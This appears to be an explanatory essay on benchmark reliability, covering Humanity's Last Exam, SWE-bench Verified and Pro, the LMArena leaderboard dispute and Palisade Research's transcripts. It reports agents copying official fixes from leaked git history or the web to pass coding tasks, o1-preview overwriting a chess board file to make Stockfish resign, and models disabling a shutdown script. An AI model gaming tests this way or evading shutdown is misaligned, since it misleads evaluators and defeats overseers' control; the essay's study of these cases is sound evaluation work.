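Developers kept reporting scores on the original Humanity's Last Exam after the revised version came out. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* lists results dated as late as June 2026. On the 2,158 questions without images, Kimi K2.6 Thinking scored 55.5%, Zoom's own system 55.2% and GLM 5.2 54.7%. The highest and lowest of these scores differ by about 17 questions, while at the organisers' error rate of 15.4%, about 330 of the 2,158 questions have a disputed answer.

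The faulty answers matter more now than they did at first. When the organisers tested OpenAI's o1 around the time of release, it scored 8%, and almost all of its mistakes would still have been mistakes if the faulty answers had been corrected. If a model scores 55% today and never matches a wrong official answer, it has answered about 65% of the sound questions correctly. Its score on the original test can't go much above 85% unless it has memorised wrong answers. The organisers acknowledge this limit, and in their Nature paper they announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version for researchers to move to as models approach the limit.

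Developers have an understandable reason to keep using the old questions, since a score on a corrected version can't be compared with everyone else's older scores. Correcting the public questions also makes the private set harder to use. Outsiders can't check the private set's answers, and it probably has similar faults because its questions came from the same contributors and reviewers. If the organisers adopted Alibaba's revisions for the public questions alone, models would score 7 to 10 points higher on the public set than on the private one, which would look like contamination even in a model that had never seen either.

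Developers could remove part of this difficulty by publishing each model's answers along with its score. When a correction changes only the official answer, anyone could then re-mark the old responses in minutes and produce a new ranking without rerunning any models. Revised questions would still need new runs, and some older models may no longer be available.

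## The coding test SWE-bench Verified

A software bug can have many correct fixes, so SWE-bench, a benchmark from 2023, grades each answer by running it rather than comparing it with one official answer. Anyone can download its tasks, its grading tests, many agents' answers and many transcripts. People have used each kind of material to find different errors.

### How a task works

SWE-bench takes its 2,294 tasks from 12 public projects written in Python. Each task began as an issue, which is a report on GitHub of a bug or missing feature. A human programmer later resolved each issue. The agent gets the text of the issue and a copy of the project's repository (its files) from just before the fix. It must write a patch, a set of changes to the code.

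The grader is a set of small test programs that the agent never sees. Some failed before the human fix and passed after it, so they should show whether the agent's patch resolves the issue. The others passed both before and after the fix, so they show whether the patch broke anything else. The agent solves the task only if its patch passes every test.

OpenAI used SWE-bench as one of several evaluations for judging dangerous autonomy. Under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for tracking severe risks, the ability to complete software tasks alone was a key part of the "Medium" risk level for model autonomy. If the tests rejected good patches, OpenAI could wrongly conclude that a model was below that level.

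### The 2024 screening

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that some tasks were nearly impossible for reasons unrelated to skill. In one, the patch had to produce a warning with the exact wording that the project's developers had settled on in a discussion the agent couldn't see. OpenAI credits Tao Lin with first pointing out many of these problems.

OpenAI and SWE-bench's creators recruited 93 Python developers to check 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task on how vague the issue was and how likely the tests were to reject a valid fix. A serious objection from any of the three removed the task. The developers objected to 38.3% of the tasks for vagueness and to 61.1% for unfair tests. Many tasks had both faults, and 68.3% of the sample failed the screening. OpenAI chose 500 of the roughly 540 remaining tasks to form SWE-bench Verified.

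OpenAI's GPT-4o scored at best 16% on the original set and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, so the screening probably removed impossible tasks rather than just making the set easier.

It must also have removed many sound tasks, because a single mistaken objection was enough to exclude one. OpenAI accepted this loss, which was reasonable because it had plenty of tasks to spare.

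A more serious weakness was that both ratings covered only faults that make a task unfairly hard. Developers who noticed that a test was too easy to pass could mention it only in a box for other comments. The screening therefore protected less against wrong patches passing than against correct patches failing.

### Wrong patches that passed

Companies and researchers submit their agents' patches to get a place on SWE-bench's public leaderboard, and most of these patches are public. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) ran stronger tests on the ones that had passed.

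The researchers had GPT-4o write extra tests for each task, then ran the tests on both the official human fix and the agent's patch. When the two behaved differently, two of the researchers read the code and decided whether the original tests had been too weak. For example, one task was to make a charting library handle missing values when fitting a curve to *x* and *y* data. The original test covered only the case where both had missing values. A patch from an IBM agent passed that test but raised an error when only *x* had missing values.

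Yu and colleagues found 26 tasks in Verified with tests this weak. Agents had submitted 584 passing patches for those tasks, and 92 of them (15.7%) were wrong. The program that reads the test results also often misread a test's name when its log entry ran over more than one line, and correcting the program exposed 79 wrong passes. Allowing for overlap, the two problems produced 169 wrong passes.

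These corrections changed 11 of the 45 positions on the leaderboard. Amazon's agent had been first with 55.0%, ahead of one called devlo with 54.2%. Amazon's lost seven passes and devlo lost three, which left both on 53.6%. The average entry lost fewer than four passes, or about 0.75 percentage points, so the rankings moved mainly because the scores were close.

According to the same study, the misread logs had corrupted the marking records of 271 of the 500 tasks. The fault led to only 79 wrong passes, so it caused none on at least 192 of those tasks.

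The 169 is a minimum because Yu and colleagues could test only the 81.6% of tasks that at least one agent had solved, and they had to leave out agents whose makers had not published patches. Writing the extra tests cost an average of $1.60 per task, so other outsiders could afford to do the same.

Far more of the passes were undeserved by a stricter standard, which is whether a project's maintainers would accept the patch. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, paid the maintainers of open-source projects to review patches that had passed Verified, along with the original human fixes. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' passing patches. Some of the rejected patches may have worked, since maintainers also reject working code that is badly written, but a score of 80% still overstates how often the agent produces something its users would accept.

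### Fixes left in the repository's history

Most programmers use a program called git to record every change to a project. SWE-bench's creators had tried to delete all the changes made after each issue, but some remained in the copies they gave to agents. An agent could list the later changes, find the human fix and copy it.

Jacob Kahn, a manager at Meta's AI research lab FAIR, reported "multiple loopholes" of this kind on GitHub in September 2025, according to The Star's *Popular AI model performance benchmark may be flawed, Meta researchers warn* (2025). As with the stray string in Cybench, the evidence came from transcripts, which contain the commands agents used to find the fix. Anyone could look up the same commands, so it hardly matters here that Meta competes with the companies whose models were on the leaderboard.

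The SWE-bench team replied that the problem affected a tiny fraction of runs, based on a quick preliminary search. The team had no automatic way to check the older transcripts, so the true number is unknown. It issued new copies of the test environments without the later changes. Its members said they had read many transcripts but missed the loophole because only recent models had begun to use it. The team also started building a website for browsing the transcripts, which people previously had to download in bulk.

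The repair missed some versions of the test. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that in SWE-bench Multilingual, a sister benchmark, the clean-up had covered only projects written in Python. When the researchers removed the remaining history, Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8 points and Kimi 2.6's by 5, and none of the eight models they tested scored higher. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) still found Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the official fix in the history of a Verified task.

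### A correct patch that fails

Progress on Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every objection.

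One of the tasks comes from pylint, a program that checks Python code. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of a program's structure. According to the issue, these diagrams ignore type hints, which are a programmer's notes on what kind of value a variable should hold. In the issue's short example, the variable `a` has the hint `str`, meaning text, and the diagram should show `a : String`.

Suppose an agent writes a function to read the hint, names it `read_type_hint`, and produces the correct diagram. The grader then opens the test file, which begins by importing several pylint functions by name, including `get_annotation`, which the human programmer added in the official fix. The issue never mentions that name. Python can't find the function, so it reports an import error and stops before running any of the tests. The grader records a failure, although the agent has done everything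 the issue required.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required unstated details like this one. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that the issue didn't mention. For example, one human fix had resolved three issues, and the tests covered all three, but the agent saw only one. Another 5.1% of tasks had other serious faults, which brings the total to 59.4%, or 82 tasks.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them and where faults should be most common. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and that is a minimum because OpenAI didn't audit the other 362. Even this minimum is well above the 5–10% estimated in Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page from a research group that runs the test independently.

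All 82 tasks had passed review by three developers in 2024. A test that imports `get_annotation` looks harmless until someone writes a good patch without a function of that name, which the test then rejects. The developers had only the issues and the tests to work from. Two years later, OpenAI could use o3's failed attempts to decide where to look for flaws.

### Evidence that models had seen the answers

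If nobody could solve the 82 faulty tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, and a score of 80.9% would be nearly perfect. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks, worth 6.2 percentage points, that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required an option called `edit_only` that wasn't requested in the issue. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that the software project Django had added an option with this name around version 4.1.

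That could have come from Django's public release notes, without the model having seen the benchmark. To look for stronger evidence, OpenAI gave GPT-5 the official fix and tests for each task and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns to try to get them to recite details. Each model reproduced the official fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini produced most of one fix from little more than the task's ID. OpenAI published one example for each model but not how often the questioning succeeded.

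OpenAI had warned of this in 2024, saying that models trained on text from the internet were likely to be contaminated. Other researchers had also found signs of contamination before the audit. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* (2025) reports that leading models could name the file that needed changing from the issue alone up to 76% of the time. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) found that Claude models were six times better at this on Verified than on other benchmarks. A model that knows Django well might guess the right file without having seen the task, but guessing alone is a hard way to explain that difference.

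The most detailed test came later, in *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026). Human experts split each issue into pieces and showed them to a model one at a time, from the vaguest to the most specific, to see what it could recall. Every model showed clear signs of contamination on more than 65% of the tasks, though that figure appears to include cases where the model only named the right file or function. On more than 18% of the tasks, the model recalled part of the official patch or its tests, which is much stronger evidence.

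The submitted patches alone are weaker evidence of whether a model remembers the official fixes. The benchmark's team searched them for exact copies of those fixes and found that entries matched on an average of 6.7% of tasks, or about 34 of the 500 (SWE-bench, 2025). Some of these fixes may be so short that any competent programmer would write the same thing, and a model that remembers a fix can still write it differently.

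The search also raised a false alarm. One entry, from an agent called Honeycomb, appeared to match the official fix on 78.7% of the tasks. Its makers had apparently uploaded the wrong file, which contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. On the 500 that counted, the match rate was an ordinary 3.2%. The team published the suspicion and the explanation together, so nobody had to retract an accusation.

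### What an audit of failures misses

OpenAI had a commercial interest in how people saw this benchmark. According to METR, models from its rival Anthropic had led Verified for most of its history. OpenAI had helped create Verified, so its audit doesn't count as an outside reviewer catching an error. It also had the data whether or not anyone published them.

The choice of tasks to audit matters more than the auditor's motive. An audit of failures can find correct patches that the tests rejected, but not wrong patches that they accepted. Suppose a model passes 400 of 500 tasks, but 40 of those passes are wrong patches and 60 of the 100 failures are correct ones. The published score is 80% and the true score is 84%. A reviewer who corrects only the failures gets 92%, which is further from the true score than the published one.

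OpenAI's audit also covered only tasks that its own model, o3, had trouble with. If a test happened to suit the way o3 writes patches but rejected good patches from Claude or Gemini, o3 would have passed it every time and OpenAI would never have reviewed it. Outside AI, reviewers with a stake in the result tend to favor their own side. This is a subtle form of that bias, and it can be unintentional.

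Reviewers who looked only at failures would also miss tasks that developers left out. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI reported GPT-5's score on 477 of the 500 tasks and Anthropic reported Claude 3.7 Sonnet's on 489, because the rest didn't run reliably on their systems. A model that solves 75% of 477 tasks would score about 72% if the other 23 counted as failures.

OpenAI didn't publish a corrected score, though. It stopped reporting Verified results and asked other developers to do the same. That decision depends more on how many errors there were than on whether they raised or lowered scores. OpenAI also tested for contamination, which does raise scores, and found it in its own GPT-5.2 as well as in rival models.

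Independent work mostly supports the decision. Yu and colleagues confirmed that the tests were unreliable, though the errors they found were in the opposite direction and on a smaller scale. Three other studies found signs that models have memorized the tasks. The evidence is weaker for OpenAI's claim that improvements on Verified "increasingly reflect" exposure to the benchmark during training, because none of these studies measured how many points memorization adds to the scores of older and newer models.

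### The same faults in SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in a similar way, but withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. In eight months, the best score on Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3%, and OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of those tasks are broken.

This time OpenAI screened the whole public set. An automatic filter checked the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated these tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 to be broken. Human engineers also reviewed them, five to a task, and found 249 broken. OpenAI also counted tests that let incomplete fixes pass, which an audit of failures would tend to miss. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of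 all the tasks, compared with 4.1% in the AI-assisted review. Nobody reviewed the other 445 tasks as closely, so the total number of broken tasks could be higher.

The best model's score of 80.3% is hard to reconcile with these numbers. The engineers judged 34.1% of the tasks broken. If 9.4% of all tasks were too lenient, the other 24.7% had faults that should usually make a good patch fail, so a legitimate score shouldn't go much above 75%. Either the engineers were too strict, or models passed some tasks using knowledge they shouldn't have had.

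There is good evidence that models had such knowledge, because Pro's environments contained the same loophole as Verified's. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) compared scores with and without the later history. Removing it lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%, Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 3.66 points and GPT-5.4's by 3.32. Models used the history much more when someone suggested it. Qwen3.6 27B, a small model, scored 17 points higher when instructed to inspect the later history than when it had no access to it.

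Two companies with their own benchmarks to promote found larger effects. Datacurve reported that Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had looked up the fix in more than 12% of the runs it reviewed, according to ProPakistani's *Claude AI Models Found Using Benchmark Loophole to Get Higher Scores* (2026). These runs made up about 25% of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, read runs by Opus 4.8 Max and found that it had looked up the fix online in 57% of them and in the git history in 9%.

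Datacurve's and Cursor's interest is a reason to be cautious about the size of these figures, but not to doubt that the problem is real. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* found that Opus 4.6 opened the official fix on only 4.67% of tasks. It also found that GPT-5.4 did so on 5.33%, whereas Datacurve reported no such cases for that model. The instructions and tools that each team gave the models could account for much of the difference, so a rate from one set of transcripts may not apply to another.

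OpenAI's list of the main types of fault in Pro doesn't include the leaked history, even though removing that history would have lowered the score of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by about twice as many points as that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4. A reviewer looking only for ways to hurt a rival would have put it near the top of the list. OpenAI more likely missed it, or left it out, because its audit was designed to find faults in the tasks and the tests.

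## The dispute over a chatbot leaderboard

Chatbot Arena ranks AI models by asking members of the public which of two answers they prefer, so it has no official answers or grading programs to check. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched it in 2023, and it later became a company called LMArena, now Arena. Two disputes arose over it in April 2025. In the first, LMArena released data to answer complaints about a Meta model. In the second, researchers, most of whom worked for a company on the leaderboard, accused LMArena of favouring large developers.

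### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question and gets answers from two models without seeing their names. The visitor then votes for one answer or declares a tie. LMArena converts the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a formula also used to rate players in sports and online games. On LMArena's scale, a model with score *A* beats one with score *B* with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400)).

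A model that leads another by 100 points therefore wins about 64% of their matchups. The method can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as both have been compared with some of the same other models.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), the study behind the second dispute, reports that LMArena had published its past leaderboards and about two million votes, some 90% of them without the questions and answers. Before releasing votes, LMArena removed suspicious ones, repeated questions and every vote on an unreleased model. Developers could test unreleased models on the site under codenames. A developer could ask for 20% of the data involving its own models. A developer that ran its model on its own servers could also record every question the model received.

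### The Llama 4 conversations

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, a version of it ranked second on the leaderboard, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had labelled that version "experimental", but many people assumed it was the one they could download. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users of the public version soon noticed it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the leaderboard version.

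LMArena responded to the complaints by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's contests, with the questions, both answers and the votes. In these contests, the model consistently wrote longer, more heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog complained that nearly every answer began by praising the user's question. Another thought some of the winning answers were obnoxious and bad.

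In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that LMArena also added the public version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below months-old rivals.

The main error was to attribute the high rank to the model Meta had released, when it belonged to a different one. The conversations didn't expose this error. Users had already noticed it by trying the public version, and LMArena confirmed it by testing that version. The conversations did add a plausible reason for the high rank, which was the model's use of flattery and emojis. They couldn't show how many votes this style had won, because the competing answers also differed in content. To measure that, LMArena would have had to show voters the same answers with and without the flattery and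 emojis.

Surge AI, which sells human-labelled data, rechecked 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. It would have disagreed with about half if the votes had been random, so by Surge's standards the voters did no better than chance. That result is surprising enough to raise doubts about how Surge picked the votes and counted ties. Surge also had a commercial reason to find fault with unpaid voters.

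### Private tests of many versions

*The Leaderboard Illusion* came out at the end of the same month. Eight of its 13 authors worked at Cohere or its research arm, and Cohere's models were on the leaderboard. They disclosed this and said they began investigating after one of their models, Aya Expanse, seemed to appear in too few contests. When they asked LMArena about it in November 2024, they learned that some developers were privately testing several versions of a model.

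Their evidence came from five sources:

| Data | Amount | Who could get it |
|---|---|---|
| Votes that LMArena had released | About 2 million | Anyone |
| Past leaderboards | 14,300 entries for 243 models | Anyone |
| Contests involving Cohere's models | 43,729 | Cohere, on request |
| Questions sent to Cohere's models | 197,217 | Cohere |
| Contests collected from the site by a script | 5,864 | Anyone who ran a similar script in early 2025 |

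The best-known finding came from the script, which sent the anonymous models questions about who they were and who had trained them. From January to March 2025, it found 27 unreleased models whose replies named Meta, including ones codenamed "goose" and "jerky", and ten whose replies named Google. It found another 16 from Meta on a separate leaderboard for models that can interpret images.

The study identified two of Meta's 27 models from a single reply each, and a model can be wrong about who made it. Google DeepMind disputed some of the study's numbers, according to Particle News' *LM Arena defends Chatbot Arena benchmark amid transparency concerns*. But LMArena didn't challenge the count for Meta in its published reply, and it later reported more than 300 pre-release tests in total.

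A developer could see every private version's score before choosing which version to release, while the public would see only the released version's score. Singh and colleagues had no access to the private scores, so they could not tell whether Meta had released its highest-scoring version.

### The best of several noisy scores

Choosing the highest score raises the expected result even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose that a model's true score is 1,200 and that each test gives either 1,190 or 1,210, with equal probability. A developer that tests the model once will get 1,200 on average. If it submits the same model under two names and reports the higher score, it will report 1,210 unless both tests come out low, which happens a quarter of the time. The average is then

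0.75 × 1,210 + 0.25 × 1,190 = 1,205.

With five submissions, the average is above 1,209, although the model is no better.

Singh and colleagues calculate that the random error in a score after 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of 6.34 points. The table shows how far, on average, the best of several scores would exceed the versions' mean true score. The last column is for versions whose true scores differ with a standard deviation of 20 points, an example from the study's appendix.

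| Versions tested | Identical versions | Versions that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | +4 | +12 |
| 10 | +10 | +32 |
| 27 | +13 | +42 |
| 50 | +14 | +47 |

(For 50 differing versions, the study gives 56 points, because it uses an approximation that runs high.)

A 13-point gain only raises a model's win rate against an equal opponent from 50% to 52%. But scores on the leaderboard were close together. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya Vision 8B, and got scores of 1,069 and 1,052. Four other models ranked between the two copies.

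When the versions differ, most of the gain comes from a real advantage in winning votes. With 27 versions, the chosen one would be about 38 points better than average, and luck would add only about four more. New votes after release would eventually remove the four points but not the 38. However, the Llama 4 conversations suggest that those 38 points may not represent better answers.

### Unequal access to data

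Singh and colleagues estimated that Google received 19.2% of all the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%, based on how often each company's models appeared in contests. The 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, received a combined 29.7%. Another 41 models with fully open-source licences received 8.8% in total.

The study also compared developers by the highest rate at which any one of their models appeared in a day's contests. One Google model appeared in 34% of the contests the script collected in a day, while the highest rate for any model from the small company Reka was 3.3%. Using each developer's highest rate creates the same problem that the study criticises. The daily rates were noisy because the script collected only about 150 contests a day, and Google had many more models and days that could produce a high rate. Chance could explain part of the tenfold gap, but surely not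 all of it.

Access to the data could help a developer train models to win votes, because some questions recur. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% came up again word for word in January. To measure the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a small Cohere model, taking 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples from the Arena. They used GPT-4o to judge each version's answers against those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions from Arena users. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Scores on MMLU, the academic test, fell slightly, so the Arena data seems to have improved the model's performance on Arena questions rather than its general ability.

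### LMArena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* welcomed some of the recommendations but called several claims wrong:

| Claim in the study | LMArena's objection | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Testing ten private versions can add about 100 points | The simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes | Authors lowered the estimate; size still disputed |
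| Training on Arena data can improve performance by 112% | ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and no human votes | Authors narrowed the claim |
| Open-source models got 8.8% of the data | Open models account for 40.9% | The two sides used different definitions |
| Identical models got notably different scores | The confidence intervals overlap | Both sides are right |
| The policy on private testing was unstated | LMArena published it in March 2024 | LMArena promised to make it more explicit |
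| Large developers got preferential treatment | Any developer may test as many versions as capacity allows | Still disputed |

LMArena's criticism of the 100-point figure was right. For the best of ten versions to gain that much, the versions' scores would need a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the authors had chosen the spread rather than measured it. In a May 2025 revision, they reduced the gain to about 50 points for 20 versions but left the old figure in a summary box. LMArena's own figure of 11 points, which covers only luck, is close to the 14 in the table for 50 identical versions. LMArena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, which a good benchmark should help developers find. Even so, a developer that tests 27 versions has an advantage over one that tests a single version.

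*The Leaderboard Illusion* also narrowed its claim about training. The first version of its abstract said that Arena data could improve performance by up to 112% "on the arena distribution". The abstract of the NeurIPS conference version gives the same figure for ArenaHard only.

LMArena's correction of the study's 8.8% figure was largely unfounded. The figure covered only fully open-source models, and adding open-weight models brings the study's total to 38.5%, close to LMArena's 40.9%.

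LMArena pointed out that the scores for the identical copies of Aya Vision had margins of error of roughly 20 to 27 points, which "The Leaderboard Illusion" left out although LMArena had shared them. A gap of 17 points is therefore no surprise. But the paper's point was that a developer gains by reporting the higher score, even if two copies of one model differ by 17 points through chance alone. The paper also reported scores of 1,097 and 1,059 for two different versions of a larger Cohere model. If those scores were about as uncertain, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3% of the time, so the versions probably did differ.

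In a March 2024 post, LMSYS (2024), the group that then ran the Arena, mentioned working with developers to bring in their latest models. However, LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that developers could test several versions, so the old policy evidently hadn't made this clear. LMArena also said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues had already partly addressed this, saying that they had submitted private versions as experiments for the study and that Cohere had never done so before. Although all developers may have been allowed to test many versions, Singh and colleagues suspected that only some knew about the option. They found no private models from academic laboratories.

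### What LMArena changed

LMArena promised to mark retired models clearly. It also agreed that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the released model's score "provisional" until that model had collected 2,000 new votes. A developer that tested exactly ten versions could avoid the label. If LMArena pooled the new votes with the old ones, they would remove only part of the effect of luck on the score. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, an initial error of 13 points would shrink to about eight.

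The current policy is stricter. Arena now marks any score that uses pre-release votes as preliminary until the model has enough new votes. But the company never adopted the study's main recommendation, to publish the score of every version tested. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* says the company shares the results of private tests with the developer, who can withdraw a model before testing ends.

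Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, had asked for something similar: a note beside each top model giving the number of versions its developer had tested and their scores. He was disappointed by LMArena's first response on social media, in which it stressed that it published only the scores of released models. That didn't address the complaint that developers could choose which model to release after seeing the scores.

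### Which claims outsiders could check

Anyone could use the past leaderboards to check how much data each group of models had received and which models had stopped appearing. According to the study, LMArena had "silently" retired 205 of the 243 public models while officially listing only 47 as retired. The two groups must overlap, because they add up to 252, more than the number of public models. The study's percentages imply that about 108 open models were silently retired and that these made up 66% of all silent retirements. That would put the total at about 164, still more than three times the number officially listed.

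Readers can catch another mistake in Cohere's summary of the study. The summary, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), says that proprietary developers got 62.8% of the data. In the study, that figure is the combined share of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and Meta's models are open-weight. The share for all proprietary models was 61.4%.

Other claims are harder to check. Outsiders can't repeat the training experiment exactly, because it used a Cohere base model and a private Cohere dataset. They can no longer repeat the search for private models either, because LMArena removed those models from the site and their votes from the published data. They can inspect the codenames and sample replies in the study's appendix, but they have to trust that the script recorded them accurately.

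Cohere stood to gain if people trusted the leaderboard less, while LMArena's business depended on that trust and on cooperation from the large developers. The study's errors mostly made LMArena look worse, and in its reply LMArena counted only the smaller part of the advantage from private testing. The experiment with pollution auditors would lead one to expect this kind of bias, though here each side had an opponent with a reason to check its work. The researchers corrected two of their most striking numbers because of LMArena's objections, and LMArena changed its rules in response to the study.

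Neither side published the evidence that would settle the central dispute. LMArena could have listed the scores of Meta's 27 private versions, with their margins of error, without revealing how Meta built them. Readers could then have seen whether Meta released its highest-scoring version and how much the versions differed. Without those scores, readers can calculate how much a developer could gain from private testing, but not how much Meta actually gained.

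## Palisade's released transcripts of chess and shutdown tests

Palisade Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models and campaigns on the risks they pose, released far more of its evidence than either side in the leaderboard dispute. In 2025 it published transcripts from two experiments, one in which AI models cheated at chess and another in which they disabled a script that was about to shut them down. Critics used both sets of transcripts to challenge Palisade's conclusions.

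### The chess experiment

Between January 10 and February 13, 2025, Palisade told seven language models to win against Stockfish, a chess program that plays much better than any human. Each model played Black and entered its moves by running a small program. It could also run other commands on the computer that held the game, and Palisade told it to look around before starting.

The model then repeatedly reviewed the output of its last command, updated its plan, chose a next step and ran another command. If it explored its environment, it could find the file that stored the position of every piece. Overwriting that file with a winning position for Black could make Stockfish resign. TIME describes a run in which OpenAI's o1-preview did this after writing that its task was to win but "not necessarily to win fairly". There were other ways to cheat, and *Sore loser* (Morris, 2025) reports that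 some models used Stockfish itself to help them win.

According to TIME, o1-preview tried to cheat in 37% of its runs and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. OpenAI's newer o1 and o3-mini didn't cheat. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only after Palisade told them that normal play wouldn't work.

These rates are rough. Palisade left out early runs in which o1-preview had cheated more often, because the rate later dropped, possibly after OpenAI changed the model. R1 was so popular at the time that its service became unreliable, and Palisade couldn't give it as much time to think as o1-preview. Jeffrey Ladish, Palisade's director, told TIME that developers often change their models without telling anyone. So someone who repeated the test a month later and saw less cheating couldn't tell whether Palisade had made a mistake or OpenAI had changed o1-preview. The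 published transcripts avoid this problem because they record what the model did at the time.

### Fraser's reading of the transcripts

The data scientist Colin Fraser went through Palisade's published transcripts in February 2025. He credited Palisade for releasing them but made three objections: an AI judge had scored the runs, a run could count as a "success" without the model winning the game, and he couldn't find a single run in which the cheating had worked.

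Using an AI judge is a reason to check the scores, but it isn't an error in itself. Palisade's head of research, Dmitrii Volkov, has said that the experiment used scores from both people and a language model.

The second objection matters more. A model that secretly asked another copy of Stockfish which moves to play, for example, could carry out its plan and still lose. If Palisade counted such a run as a success, the 6% figure would be correct by its definition, but most readers would think o1-preview had won 6% of its games by cheating.

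The third objection is hard to reconcile with the run that TIME describes, in which Stockfish resigned. Fraser may not have seen that run. According to the published rates, o1-preview succeeded in about one in six attempts, so someone who read ten attempts at random would have about a 17% chance of finding no successes. But that can't be the full explanation, because some of the runs Fraser examined were labeled "successful". The first of these was a run by R1, which never succeeded according to the rates given to TIME. Palisade's human scorers may have overruled the AI judge before the final count, or Fraser and TIME may have had different versions of the data.

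In a talk a month later, *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade*, Palisade's Volkov (2025) described a viral thread that accused people of "parroting extraordinary claims". He said that after Palisade showed the writer its data, the writer agreed Palisade was right and retracted the claim. Volkov didn't name the writer, but the words he quoted match Fraser's. Fraser doesn't seem to have confirmed the retraction publicly, and Volkov didn't say which claim it covered. If it was the claim that no cheating had worked, that report was a false alarm. The objection to the definition of success could still be right.

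Volkov used the episode to explain how Palisade keeps its data. An independent service records every exchange with a model, so nobody at Palisade can alter it afterwards. The scores go into the same archive as the code, under the rule that "if it's not in the repo, it's not in the paper". Software then draws the charts and builds the paper from that archive. If a chart shows 13%, anyone with access can trace that figure to the scores and then to the original transcripts.

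This protects well against invented data and copying mistakes, and few AI research groups do as much. It doesn't show that the judge applied the right criteria, because a run that the judge wrongly labelled a success would keep that label through every step.

Palisade later repeated the experiment with o3, a newer OpenAI model, and reported a larger effect. It wrote in the revised paper's abstract that reasoning models such as o3 and R1 "will often hack the benchmark by default". "Often" is a strong word for R1 if it still cheated in only 11% of runs.

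### Whether the models were hacking

A different argument began in December 2025 under Palisade's online appeal for donations. Both sides accepted that models had edited the game's files, but they disagreed about what the transcripts meant.

The commenter 1a3orn argued that "hacking" suggests getting into a system you weren't meant to enter, defeating its security, and gaining an advantage that everyone would call unfair. None of these clearly applied to the chess test. Palisade had given the models access to the files and told them to look around, and there was no security to defeat. The models were told to win rather than to play as well as possible, and the game wasn't part of a tournament or a test of playing strength.

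Editing a game file is often innocent. A Stockfish programmer might do it to check that the program resigns when it is losing badly. 1a3orn also imagined locking Ladish in a room whose electronic lock opens only if he beats Stockfish. If Ladish got out by changing the game file, it would be unfair to tell everyone that he cheats under pressure. 1a3orn thought Palisade had done much the same to the models, and that headlines about cheating AI were the predictable result.

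Defenders of the paper replied that it was about specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task in a way its author didn't intend, and that unclear tasks make this possible. In a well-known earlier case, an AI that was supposed to win a boat race went round in circles collecting points. Researchers described that as gaming the task without suggesting that the AI was malicious. Defenders also argued that people do give AI agents instructions like "get the tests to pass and don't stop until they do", so it is worth knowing what the agents will do.

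1a3orn accepted that unclear instructions can be worth studying, but only if they are good enough that a failure reveals something about whoever receives them. If you wave at some fallen branches and ask landscapers to clear up the mess, and they also knock down a gazebo, something is wrong with the landscapers. But you are at fault if they throw away your unlabelled sculpture made of branches.

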